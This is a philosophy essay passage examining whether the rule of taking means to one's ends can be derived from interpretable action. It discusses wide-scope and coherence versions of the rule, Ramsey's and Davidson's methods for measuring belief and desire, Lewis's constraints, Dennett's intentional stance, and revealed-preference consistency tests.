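# Does the rule of taking the means to one's ends follow from interpretable action?

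## The means-end rule and the claim that it can be derived

Instrumental rationality is the part of practical rationality that concerns means and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) opens by defining a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who decides to give up smoking and then does nothing towards it falls short of this. The means-end rule is that one should take the means to one's ends. Most philosophers accept it in some form, and many regard it as the one requirement of practical reason that needs no defence. They agree much less about its exact wording and the source of its authority. One proposal is to derive the rule, rather than assume it, from the conditions under which an observer can make sense of what an agent does.

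### Mara and the 7:10

Mara wants to be at work by nine, and the 7:10 train is the only way to get there. Being at work by nine is her end, the thing she is set on bringing about, and catching the train is a means to it. Philosophers use "means" for actions rather than tools, and not only for actions that cause the end. Playing one measure is a means to playing a sonata because it is part of it, and registering for a conference is a means to attending because it meets a precondition. Catching the 7:10 is a necessary means because Mara can't be at work by nine without it. It is also a sufficient means if it guarantees that she arrives by nine, but that depends on the railway signals as well as on her.

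A desire is a state that disposes an agent to do what it believes will bring something about. The definition mentions belief because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of desire, a simpler one has a problem. If desiring something were just being disposed to act so as to bring it about, a woman with a stutter would desire to stutter. When the definition includes belief, what Mara's desire leads her to do depends on what she believes. If she thought a 7:25 bus would also do, the same desire might lead her to the bus stop.

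Mara may also want to live in Lisbon and do nothing about it, and nobody would call her irrational for that. An intention is different from such a desire because someone who intends something has settled on it. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay says that having an end involves resolve and commitment, which wishing does not. This difference matters because the proposal starts from desires, while most careful versions of the rule start from intentions.

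"Reason" is ambiguous too. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent in fact acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) presents this distinction as the starting point of most contemporary work. One consideration can be both kinds of reason, as when Mara walks to the station because the train will get her to work by nine. But suppose the railway changed the timetable overnight and the 7:10 now stops halfway. Mara hasn't heard and still walks to the station. Her motivating reason is that, as she believes, the train will get her to work by nine. Since this is no longer true, it doesn't count in favour of going.

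Suppose that a neighbour watches Mara leave the house at ten to seven every working day, hurry to the station, and stay at home on Saturdays. The neighbour can make sense of this pattern by attributing to her a desire to be at work by nine and a belief about the trains. Conduct is interpretable when it fits some attribution of beliefs and desires that meets fixed constraints of consistency. If the neighbour could attribute a new desire to Mara every minute (to walk, then to stand, then to sit facing backwards), any conduct would fit and the attribution would explain nothing. The attributed desires must therefore be stable, meaning that they stay the same across all the occasions from which the observer interprets the agent.

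### The claim and the people behind it

The first premise of the derivation is that an agent's reasons for acting are whatever makes its conduct interpretable, given stable desires. The second is that the fact that an action is a means to something the agent wants makes conduct interpretable in this way. The conclusion is that anyone who has an end has reason to take the means to it.

In Mara's case, the argument is that the neighbour makes sense of her early walk through the fact that the train gets her to work, so this fact is her reason. Since she wants to be at work by nine, she therefore has reason to catch the 7:10. The argument can easily shift from motivating reasons, which an observer seems to find, to the normative reasons that a rule needs.

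The fullest account of this kind is Beesley's (2011) Nottingham doctoral thesis, *Making sense of reasons*, which explains practical reasons by what agents must be like to be interpretable. It builds on Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from their behaviour. Beesley offers the account as a credible option and explicitly does not claim that it is true. Several other philosophers hold related views. Christine Korsgaard, David Velleman and Alan Goldman trace the force of reasons to what it takes to be an agent. For Mark Schroeder, a reason is a fact that helps to explain why an action would promote something the agent desires. Finlay, in *Explaining Reasons*, analyses normative reasons as explanations of why acting would be good in some way, where "good" is relative to an end.

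Beesley's motivation is naturalism, the view that whatever exists must fit into the world that the sciences describe. A normative reason counts in favour of something, and counting in favour does not seem to be a physical or psychological relation. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon accept this relation as basic. Naturalists object that we may not need basic normative relations to explain human judgement and conduct, and that we would still have to explain why normative facts depend on natural ones.

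For some time philosophers thought that reasons resting on desires escaped this trouble. Philippa Foot and J. L. Mackie attacked moral demands that are supposed to hold whatever one wants, but not directives of the form "if you want this, do that". Jean Hampton replied that the dependence of a directive on a desire does not explain why anyone ought to follow it. Mara's desire to be at work is a psychological fact, and no "ought" follows from it alone. Adding the means-end rule gives the "ought", but then, as James Dreier saw, the rule itself must hold for everyone regardless of desire. If it is made conditional on a desire, it becomes merely "if you want to take the means to your ends, take the means to your ends". So the means-end rule is also an unconditional demand, and a naturalist has as much to explain here as with morality. Deriving the rule from interpretability would provide that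 explanation.

### Versions of the rule

Beesley avoids stating his account in terms of an "instrumental principle", partly because philosophers have formulated it in so many ways. He prefers the principle from decision theory that one should act so as to satisfy one's preferences as far as possible. That is a reasonable choice for an account of reasons in general. But to determine whether the means-end rule follows, we need to specify its wording, because an argument may establish one version without supporting another.

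Most people would write down the narrow version: if you have an end, you ought to take the means to it. Mara has the end, so she ought to catch the train. Finlay starts from roughly this formula and revises it step by step. The means must be something the agent can do and believes to be a means, since it is not irrational to neglect a route you have never heard of. Where several routes lead to the end, it would be absurd to demand all of them, so the rule should cover only necessary means, which in this case is taking one of the routes. The agent should only have to try, since tripping on the platform would not make Mara irrational. The rule should also stop applying to an end once she gives it up.

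None of these repairs solves the main difficulty. Suppose Mara oversleeps and can reach the 7:10 only by taking her neighbour's car without asking. The narrow version implies that she ought to take it merely because she intends to arrive by nine. Philosophers call it bootstrapping when an agent creates a justification by adopting an end. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, calls this a well-known objection to every theory on which intending an end directly provides a reason for the means. The claim about interpretability has a conclusion of the same form, with "has reason" in place of "ought", which softens the objection without removing it. A defender can say that Mara has some reason to take the car, that far stronger reasons outweigh it, and that mentioning it sounds odd only because people don't mention reasons that are so heavily outweighed. Joseph Raz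 and Mark Schroeder have given that sort of answer in similar cases, and it remains in dispute.

The wide version puts the choice inside the "ought": one ought either to take the means or to give up the end. Let $E$ stand for "Mara has the end", $M$ for "Mara takes the means", and $O$ for "it ought to be that". Then the two versions are

$$\text{narrow: } E \rightarrow O(M) \qquad\qquad \text{wide: } O(\neg E \lor M)$$

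Given $E$, the narrow version yields $O(M)$ in one step. The wide version does not, because Mara can also comply by making $E$ false. She does not violate the rule if she decides to be late on the morning she overslept. John Broome and R. Jay Wallace defend wide versions, which usually also let a person comply by revising the belief that the means is necessary.

The wide version has problems too, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* collects. If Mara cannot give up either the end or the belief, she can comply only by taking the car. If one also ought to take the necessary means to whatever one ought to do, then she ought to take the car after all. Another objection is that the wide version is symmetric, treating all ways of complying as equally good. Mara could comply by catching the train, by dropping the end, or by talking herself out of what she knows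 about the timetable, and the last seems plainly worse than the others.

Finlay's difficulty bears more directly on the proposal, because it is that desires do not go away on command. Someone who values world peace, and becomes convinced that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population, will give up on bringing it about, but it would be unreasonable to ask them to stop valuing it too. Likewise, Mara may still wish she could be there by nine after deciding to be late. So an "end" in the wide version has to be something a person wills or intends. The proposal works with desires, which it holds stable. Anyone who derives the rule from it must either argue from what people want to what they intend or show that this step is unnecessary.

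### Coherence and reasons

Many philosophers accordingly state the rule as a coherence requirement, a demand that an agent's attitudes fit together whatever they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions with some care. An agent is instrumentally incoherent if, at one and the same time *t*, it

- intends at *t* to bring about E,
- believes at *t* that it will bring about E only if it intends at *t* to do M, and
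- does not intend at *t* to do M.

Each qualification excludes a case in which nothing is wrong. The belief must concern a necessary means, because if Mara thought the bus would also do, she could leave the train out of her plans without fault. The agent must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth, and knows that this will cause pain, need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. Finally, the agent must believe that the intention is necessary *now*. On Sunday evening Mara need not yet intend to step through the train door, provided she trusts herself to form that intention in the morning. But if at 6:55 on Monday she still intends to be at work by nine, believes that she will manage it only if she now intends to catch the 7:10, and has no such intention, she is incoherent. Raz remarks that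 the opportunities for this may be quite rare.

There is wide agreement that Mara on the sofa violates some requirement. It is much less clear which requirement she violates and whether she *ought* not to violate it, because "What would it be rational for Mara to do?" can mean two things. It can be a question about what would make her attitudes and actions cohere, or about what she has reason to do, which is what she asks herself when deliberating. Parfit (2001) distinguishes the two by saying that the facts provide reasons, whereas the rationality of desires and acts depends on beliefs. The two questions have the same answer when people know the relevant facts.

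What coherence requires and what a person has reason to do can differ when the person has a false belief. A drinker who wants a gin and tonic, and believes that the petrol in a bottle is gin, is coherent in intending to mix it with tonic, but has no reason to do so on a view that ties reasons to the facts. The two may differ even for someone who has every fact right. A madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows which button to press, is fully coherent if he intends to press it. He also has reason to press it if reasons come from desires, but presumably not if they come from what is of value. An intention can also cohere with only some of a person's other attitudes. If a man's strongest desire is for health but he intends from habit to smoke, intending to light up fits that intention but conflicts with his strongest desire, so he loses more coherence than he gains.

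An account built on interpretability seems to belong on the coherence side of this divide, since the neighbour checks whether Mara's conduct fits her beliefs and desires. Yet its conclusion is about what she has *reason* to do. To reach that conclusion, the account needs an argument that reasons are whatever makes conduct interpretable, and cannot simply borrow the word "reason" from ordinary speech.

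### Reasons that pass from ends to means

Under a different family of principles, if there is reason for an end, there is reason for the means. For example, Mara's contract gives her reason to be at work by nine, and this reason passes to catching the 7:10. The principles differ in what passes from end to means (an "ought", a reason at full strength, or just some reason) and in the kind of means it passes to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes six simple forms and gives counterexamples to all of them.

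| What passes to the means | To a necessary means | To a sufficient means |
|---|---|---|
| An "ought" | Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book. He must accept the commission first, but if he accepts he will very probably never write the review. | Someone ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying there would do, but costs more than the job pays. |
| A reason, at full strength | Procrastinate again: he may have less reason to accept than a prompt colleague has. | Killing oneself would end one's pangs of hunger; so would a sandwich. |
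| Some reason | College policy can improve only if somebody kills the old don who vetoes every change. | A doctor is sure to give a drug that relieves the pain. A second drug would only replace the first one's effect with its own. |

Not all of these are decisive. Benjamin Kiesewetter argues that Procrastinate ought to accept *and* ought to write the review, since otherwise he would be under several "oughts" that he could not satisfy together. The reply about thoroughly beaten reasons can be used for the don and the sandwich. But the two weakest principles, though each looks harmless alone, have absurd results when combined. Suppose Mara has reason to get to work. A necessary condition of her getting to work is that she either gets to work or sets fire to the station, and setting fire to the station is sufficient for that. So she has some reason to set fire to the station and, by the same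 steps, to do anything else.

The main point for the proposal is that these principles require a reason for the end and do not supply one. If the office is shut on Monday and Mara has no reason to be there, they give her no reason to catch the train, however firmly she intends to go. The claim about interpretability moves from *having* an end to having reason for the means, so it needs either the further premise that wanting something gives one reason to bring it about, or an argument that does not rely on reasons for ends. White finds problems with two kinds of account. Accounts on which the intention itself provides the reason face bootstrapping, while those that derive reasons for means directly from the reasons for the end fail when an agent has several permissible options. If Mara could just as well spend Monday at the Leeds office as at the York one, the reasons favour the two trains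 equally, yet once she has settled on Leeds, she should catch the Leeds train.

### Means that actually suffice

Jeremy Fix, in *The Instrumental Rule* (2020), thinks that nearly everyone has the rule wrong. On the usual formula, an agent must *intend* the means that it *believes* to be *necessary* for its end. Fix argues that the rule is to *take* means that *actually suffice* for the end. Suppose Mara intends to catch the 7:10, boards it, and sits in a tunnel until ten because of a signal failure. Her attitudes were coherent throughout, but she did not take means that sufficed, so by Fix's rule something went wrong in what she did. He holds that his version explains everything the standard one does, and also grounds conditions of correctness for exercises of the will that the standard one leaves unexplained.

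Finlay's repairs, by contrast, would not make anyone irrational for failing to do what they had no idea would help. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, if a rule can set the standard for getting an action right without treating every failure to meet it as irrational. Sergio Tenenbaum's theory also refers to sufficient means. On his view, someone who is pursuing an end must also pursue means that would be enough to achieve it, and she is irrational if she knows that she isn't doing so. This requirement starts from intentional action, which Brunero considers too narrow because one can be irrational about an intention before doing anything towards it.

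It is hard to see how interpretation alone could lead to Fix's rule. The neighbour makes sense of what Mara does through Mara's beliefs about trains, and her journey into the tunnel is as interpretable as one that ends at her desk.

### What a derivation has to achieve

*The argument must yield one of these versions.* It can fail by proving only something close to the rule, such as that Mara has some reason to catch the train. That is weaker than the claim that she ought to catch it, because other reasons can outweigh a reason. The incoherent agent on the sofa, by contrast, seems to violate a requirement every time. Decision theory, which Davidson and Beesley both use, raises the same worry, because its principle of satisfying one's desires as far as possible can differ from the means-end rule. In an example of Broome's, a man intends to buy a boat. The means-end rule directs him to the best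 way of buying one, perhaps a bank loan, but the decision-theoretic principle may direct him to take a course in seamanship and not buy a boat.

*It must leave the rule breakable.* Finlay takes this condition from Kant: a principle can guide or command someone only if it is at least logically possible to act otherwise. So it must be possible for an agent to keep an end and fail to take a means it believes necessary. Interpretivists risk ruling this out. An observer who sees Mara stay on the sofa may conclude that she never much wanted to be at work, and if every lapse is explained away like this, the rule can never be broken. Finlay adds a second condition, that the demand must be evidently reasonable to anyone who exercises reason. He argues in *Against All Reason?* that some interpretations of the rule meet one condition and some meet the other, but none meets both.

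*It must explain the rule's authority.* Timothy Schroeder, whom Beesley follows here, divides a norm into a scheme that sorts things as correct or incorrect and something that gives the sorting its force. Interpretability clearly offers a scheme, because the neighbour can sort Mara's mornings into those that fit her desires and those that do not. Whether it also supplies the force is less clear. Giving Mara the extra end of doing what the rule requires will not help, because if she fails to take the means to her ends, she will fail to take the means to this one too. Philosophers have adapted this regress from Lewis Carroll's puzzle about logical inference. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard goes further and denies that there can be any requirement to take the means unless normative principles also direct us to adopt certain ends. If she is right, no derivation that simply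 takes Mara's desires as given can succeed.

Even without Korsgaard's premise, the derivation has a gap, because a reason to be generally disposed to follow the rule is not yet a reason to follow it on each occasion. Mara can spend one Monday on the sofa and still be entirely interpretable as a commuter over the year, so anyone who bases the rule on interpretability has to explain what she did wrong that Monday.

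## Working out what an agent wants from what it does

To say what was wrong with Mara's Monday on the sofa, the neighbour has to know what she wanted that morning, but wants can't be observed directly. On working days, the neighbour sees her walk past the stop for the 7:25 bus and take the train. She may dislike buses, or she may have nothing against them but believe that this one would get her to work late. Her choice depends both on how much she wants the various outcomes and on how likely she thinks they are, so the neighbour has to work out two unknowns from each observation.

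The interpreter usually records what the agent chooses in a range of circumstances, assumes some of the agent's attitudes, infers the others from those choices, and checks whether the whole set is consistent. If it isn't, the interpreter changes the assumption and tries again. Suppose the neighbour assumes Mara knows from the timetable that the bus would get her to the office at twenty past nine. Wanting to be there by nine would then explain why she walks past the stop, and the neighbour need not assume she dislikes buses. The neighbour can test this explanation on a morning when she isn't due until ten. If she takes the bus that day, the explanation holds up, but if she still walks past the stop, she may dislike buses after all.

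### Separating belief from desire

Holding an attitude fixed "by assumption" looks like cheating, since the neighbour may simply be wrong about what Mara knows. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a way to extract the fixed point from the choices themselves. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, illustrates it with a bet on the weather. Someone may choose between these two options:

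| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If it rains | $1,000 | a kick |
| If it doesn't rain | a kick | $1,000 |

If she doesn't care which one she gets, she must think rain exactly as likely as no rain. Let $p$ be the strength of her belief that it will rain, and $u$ the value she sets on an outcome. Her indifference means that

$$p\,u(\$1{,}000) + (1-p)\,u(\text{kick}) = p\,u(\text{kick}) + (1-p)\,u(\$1{,}000),$$

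which simplifies to $(2p-1)\,(u(\$1{,}000)-u(\text{kick})) = 0$. She does prefer the money to the kick, so the second factor isn't zero, and $p$ must be one half. The interpreter has measured a belief knowing only which of two outcomes she likes better, without knowing by how much.

An event $E$ of this kind then serves to measure desires. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that yields $a$ if $E$ happens and $d$ if it doesn't, and a gamble that yields $b$ if $E$ happens and $c$ if it doesn't. The halves cancel, leaving $u(a)+u(d)=u(b)+u(c)$, or

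$$u(a)-u(b)=u(c)-u(d).$$

The step from $b$ up to $a$ is worth as much to her as the step from $d$ up to $c$. Enough comparisons like this produce a scale with equal steps, on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. The scale of values in turn measures all her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between having $c$ for certain and a gamble that yields $a$ if some event $F$ happens and $b$ if it doesn't, then

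$$p(F)=\frac{u(c)-u(b)}{u(a)-u(b)}.$$

Ramsey showed that whenever a person's choices meet certain conditions, an interpreter can treat her as if she always picked the option with the highest expected value. This requires the large assumption that there is an event like $E$ for which her indifference holds whatever pair of outcomes the interpreter attaches to it. Davidson points out that nobody can therefore assign her even a single degree of belief without good reason to accept a strong theory about the whole pattern of her choices.

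### Davidson's radical interpretation

Ramsey's method also takes for granted that the agent understands the offer. In Davidson's example, a person has to choose between an apple and a pear and points to the apple. Recording this as "chose the apple" assumes that he meant to point, that he meant the pointing to indicate a choice, and that he believed the thing was an apple. The problem becomes practical with complicated gambles, which an experimenter has to describe in words. In a 1974 essay, Davidson remarked that people may respond quite differently to two descriptions of what the experimenter regards as the same option, which the psychologist Ward Edwards had called the presentation problem.

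Davidson's answer was a theory of radical interpretation, which explains how someone could come to understand a speaker while initially knowing nothing about the speaker's language. He thinks the interpreter can tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. But which sentences a speaker holds true depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes. If a man looks at a streak of light and says "That's a shooting star", he may mean that it is a star, and believe that some stars are very small and cold. Or he may mean that it is a meteorite and have ordinary beliefs about stars. Ramsey faced a problem with the same structure, with desire in the place of meaning.

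The solution has the same form too. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas (2017) describe it in their introduction to *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter holds belief steady by the principle of charity, assuming that, other things being equal, the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and mostly consistent, and then solves for the meanings. Davidson later divided the principle into a demand for correspondence with the world and a demand for internal coherence. He allowed that the two may conflict, as when an interpreter can make sense of a speaker as rational only by attributing some false beliefs to him. By 1980 he wanted one theory that would yield desires, beliefs and meanings together, without taking any of them as known. Harnay and Rème, in the same collection, trace that ambition to his frustrations as an experimenter.

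For the means-end rule, the demand for coherence is the important half. Davidson compares it to the rule that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. Anyone who measured the rods and found the third longer than the first would suspect the ruler, because assigning lengths makes no sense without that rule. Davidson thinks preferences are nearly the same, since it is hard to say what should convince us that a man at one moment prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. He therefore doesn't regard the demand for coherence as a generous guess that observation might refute. This makes his view a form of interpretivism, on which having beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable as having them. Ramberg (2004) gives a stronger version, in which the principle governing ideal interpretation is to *maximize* the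 agent's rationality.

More than one attribution may meet these demands. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, no method could ever determine a uniquely correct set of meanings and beliefs. This doesn't trouble Davidson, who again compares the case to thermometers, where the zero is a matter of choice. That seems fair for the shooting star, where one attribution gives the speaker an odd belief and the other gives the speaker's words an odd meaning instead. It's less reassuring for ends. Suppose one attribution has Mara walking to the station to be at work by nine, and an equally good one has her walking there to see the stationmaster. On the day the stationmaster is ill, the means-end rule will direct her to different things depending on which attribution we use.

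### Lewis's constraints

David Lewis, another American philosopher, set out the constraints more explicitly. Stalnaker notes in *Lewis on Intentionality* that Lewis's treatment began as a response to Davidson. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what would have caused what. The problem is to get from these facts to Karl's beliefs and desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts settle the facts about Karl's mind, not how a real observer, who would never have so much information, could discover them. He proposes six constraints on an acceptable answer.

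| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what someone with his life history ought to believe and desire. |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires make his bodily behaviour a good way of getting what he wants. |
| Truthfulness | Given his beliefs and desires, Karl's utterances come out as truthful speech in his language. |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a reasonably simple, finite set of rules. |
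| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say. |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours. |

Lewis prefers to apply them in a definite order. The interpreter first uses charity and rationalization to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him. The interpreter then uses those attitudes, with truthfulness and generativity, to work out what Karl's sentences mean, and finally uses the triangle constraint to state his attitudes in his own words. Davidson would object that we can't make fine distinctions among a person's beliefs until we understand their speech. Still, Lewis's order suits the neighbour, who has watched Mara for a year and never spoken to her.

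Two of these constraints, rationalization and charity, bear directly on whether the means-end rule can be derived. Under rationalization, if Karl's arm goes up, the interpreter should attribute to him beliefs and desires that make it a good thing, by his own lights, for his arm to go up. This is very close to the means-end rule, except that it applies to the interpreter instead of Karl. If charity requires the interpreter to give Karl the desires he *ought* to have, the derivation assumes an "ought" from the start, and a naturalist can't claim to have explained where it came from. Beesley avoids this problem by taking his constraints only from formal decision theory and formal semantics, and argues that Davidson's theory has a reading free of prior normative commitments.

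Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later complained that he had posed the problem too individualistically, as though Karl, the person being interpreted, were the only one of his kind. Since Karl is a human being, what mental state a given state of his brain counts as may depend on what such states do in people generally. On that view, Karl can have a desire that doesn't have its usual effects in him, and an interpreter who looks at Karl alone will miss it.

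### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett approached interpretation through prediction, and distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we expect it to work as its maker or natural selection designed it to. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expect it to do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Someone playing a chess computer can't trace its circuits, but can often predict its next move by supposing that it wants to win and will notice a good move. If this strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, Dennett counts that thing as a believer in the full sense.

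Davidson and Lewis mainly ask whether an attribution fits an agent's behaviour and dispositions as a whole. Dennett emphasises predicting what the agent will do next, which is useful because an interpreter can always tailor an attribution to fit past behaviour. For example, a neighbour who credits Mara with a new desire every minute can explain everything she did on Tuesday but still can't predict what she will do on Wednesday.

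Human beings seem to adopt something like this stance before they can talk. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Bíró (1995) showed infants an animation in which a small circle reached a larger one by jumping over a barrier, and then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across, even though they had already seen the jump. Psychologists usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Infants who had first watched the circle jump with nothing in its way showed no such difference. So the infants who had seen a necessary jump apparently assumed that the circle's goal stayed the same and expected it to take the shorter route. This is evidence about what interpreters assume, not about how efficiently agents act, since the circles had no goals.

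### Why the desires must stay the same

An interpreter who keeps an agent's desires fixed can rule out some patterns of choice, and we can count how many. Suppose the station kiosk offers Mara two drinks each morning: tea or coffee on Monday, coffee or cocoa on Tuesday, and cocoa or tea on Wednesday. Each choice can go two ways, so there are $2^3 = 8$ patterns. If she has one strict ranking of the three drinks, it settles all three choices, and there are only $3! = 6$ rankings. No ranking produces the other two patterns, which are circular. In one, she takes tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea, and the other is its reverse.

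With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ patterns of choice, of which $n!$ fit a single ranking.

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit one ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

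With three drinks, someone who chose by tossing a coin would look consistent three times out of four, so the neighbour learns little if Mara looks consistent. With ten drinks, a coin-tosser would almost never look consistent, so if Mara does, the neighbour has good evidence that she ranks the drinks.

All of this depends on Mara's ranking being the same every morning. If her tastes can change overnight, she may have preferred tea to coffee on Monday and coffee to cocoa on Tuesday, and put cocoa at the top by Wednesday. Her ranking is then consistent at every moment, and her choices no longer show circular preferences. Changing tastes can explain all 8 patterns in this way, and all 1,024 with five drinks, so calling her conduct interpretable would rule out none of them. Davidson concedes the point about Ramsey's theory, which he thinks has no predictive power at all unless beliefs and values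 stay the same over time.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) had already run into this problem in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value*. They treat a circle of choices as evidence of an irrational ranking, but would reconsider if it emerged that the chooser had changed his mind along the way. This is sensible, but dangerous as a rule for interpreters, because someone who is free to suppose a change of mind after any choice need never accept that a ranking was irrational. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, credits the same paper with bringing the "money pump" into decision analysis. Mara, with her circular preferences, holds a coffee and pays a penny to swap it for tea, another to swap the tea for cocoa, and another to swap the cocoa for coffee. She ends up with coffee again, but threepence poorer. A woman whose tastes really did change before each swap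 would lose the same amount, so the loss doesn't show that a ranking was irrational.

The desires need not last for years. Davidson mentions a passing fancy to ride on a fun wheel, which lasts a few moments. Even then, there are facts about what the person would have done in those moments if she had believed that something would get her a ride. In his view, desires and beliefs may be short-lived but cannot be momentary. This is why the definition of stable desires refers to the occasions from which someone interprets the agent. If the neighbour relies on a year of mornings, Mara's desire to be at work on time has to last the year.

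Stable desires are still not enough, because an interpreter can also make trouble disappear by describing the options differently. Davidson takes his example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people in Jerusalem to make two choices. One was between an even chance of $1,000 and a certain $400. The other was between a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 and a one-in-five chance of $400. Almost everyone took the certain $400 in the first case and the chance of $1,000 in the second. If getting nothing has value zero, these choices imply

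$$u(400) > \tfrac{1}{2}u(1{,}000) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{10}u(1{,}000) > \tfrac{1}{5}u(400),$$

and the second inequality comes to $u(400) < \tfrac{1}{2}u(1{,}000)$, which contradicts the first. But Tversky himself pointed out a way round. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $400 may be a worse outcome than getting nothing when there was never anything certain to turn down. Once the interpreter counts these as two outcomes, the contradiction is gone.

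That redescription is plausible, since people do mind missing out. But some redescription is always available. If "cocoa when the alternative was tea" counts as a different drink from "cocoa when the alternative was coffee", no choices at the kiosk can ever be circular. Davidson concluded that such experiments test decision theory only if one chooses to read them that way. One can just as well assume the theory and treat the experiments as tests of what counts as a preference. So in the derivation, "interpretable" has no content until someone has fixed, before looking at the choices, how finely to divide the options, how far beliefs may vary, and which desires must stay the same.

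### A consistency test on a budget

Economists have a test that deals with some of this by using prices. If we assume that someone buys what she wants, then buying one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket would have cost less, she reveals that she strictly prefers the first, because she could have bought the other and something more. The generalized axiom of revealed preference requires that if a chain of purchases reveals that she likes basket $A$ at least as much as basket $B$, she never buys $B$ when $A$ would have cost less.

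Suppose Mara has £10 a week for coffees and sandwiches. In the first week a coffee costs £1 and a sandwich £2, and in the second week the prices are swapped.

| | Week 1 basket | Week 2 basket | Cost of week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Cost of week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 4 coffees, 3 sandwiches | 3 coffees, 4 sandwiches | £11 | £11 |
| Case B | 2 coffees, 4 sandwiches | 4 coffees, 2 sandwiches | £8 | £8 |

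In Case A she could not afford either week's basket in the other week, so her purchases reveal no preference between the two and she passes. In Case B each basket was available for £8 in the week when she spent £10 on the other one. Her purchases therefore reveal a strict preference for each basket over the other, which no fixed set of desires can explain if she always wants more of both goods.

A theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 explains why this simple test is enough. For any finite list of purchases, the axiom holds exactly when there is some utility function (a rule that gives every basket a number) such that each purchase had the highest number among the baskets she could afford. The function can always be one on which more is better and sudden jumps never occur. The proof also gives a way of constructing it. For Case A, with $c$ coffees and $s$ sandwiches, one such function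 is

$$U(c,s)=\min(c+2s,\; 2c+s).$$

In the first week her budget keeps $c+2s$ at or below 10, so $U$ can't exceed 10, and her basket of four coffees and three sandwiches reaches that maximum. The second week works the same way with the goods exchanged. The function uses no information about Mara's psychology. She may be buying lunch for a colleague, and quite different functions would fit the two baskets just as well.

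Afriat also measured how badly someone fails by how far we must shrink her budgets, when comparing baskets, before the contradictions vanish. In Case B the factor is 0.8, because neither basket is strictly better than the other once her £10 counts as £8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

Mara can't fail the test if her budgets never cross. If prices had stayed the same while her allowance rose, each larger basket would have been too expensive the week before, so she would have passed however she spent her money. Likewise, a year of identical mornings in the neighbour's record gives her almost no opportunity to contradict herself. The neighbour learns most from unusual days, such as when there is a strike or a late meeting, but Mara's desires might be different on those days.

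The largest samples come from panels of ordinary households. Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave more than a thousand Dutch adults 25 problems each. In each problem, participants divided a budget between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances for each. The rate of exchange between the accounts varied from problem to problem. The average score on Afriat's measure was about 0.88, which means that budgets had to shrink by some 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions between choices. People with higher scores also tended to have more household wealth, even after the economists adjusted for income and education. Most participants therefore behaved roughly as though they had fixed desires about money and risk. But the study only tested whether choices within a single exercise were consistent, so desires that lasted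 just half an hour could have produced the same results.

### Asking the same people again

As a young philosopher at Stanford, Davidson tested stability more directly. He and his colleague Patrick Suppes wanted to find out whether Ramsey's method worked on real people. Suppes recalls in *Memories of Donald Davidson* that both of them were naive about running experiments, so they brought in Sidney Siegel, a graduate student in psychology. According to Moscati, they ran the experiment in the spring of 1954 with nineteen male students.

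The experiment needed an event that the students thought exactly as likely as not. The experimenters made a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. They didn't use a coin because people in trial runs often preferred to win on heads. The students were indifferent about which syllable won, so a roll of ZOJ could serve as Ramsey's event $E$. Each student received $2 and chose between gambles for real money, with outcomes ranging from losing 35 cents to winning 50 cents.

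The experimenters assigned the value −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents, then looked for the sums worth −5, −3, +3 and +5 to each student. For example, a sum is worth +3 if a student is indifferent between a certain 6 cents and an even chance of winning that sum or losing 4 cents, because the average of +3 and −1 is +1. If every cent had counted equally, that sum would have been 16 cents. For the first student it was between 11 and 12 cents, so the value he placed on money rose faster than the amount.

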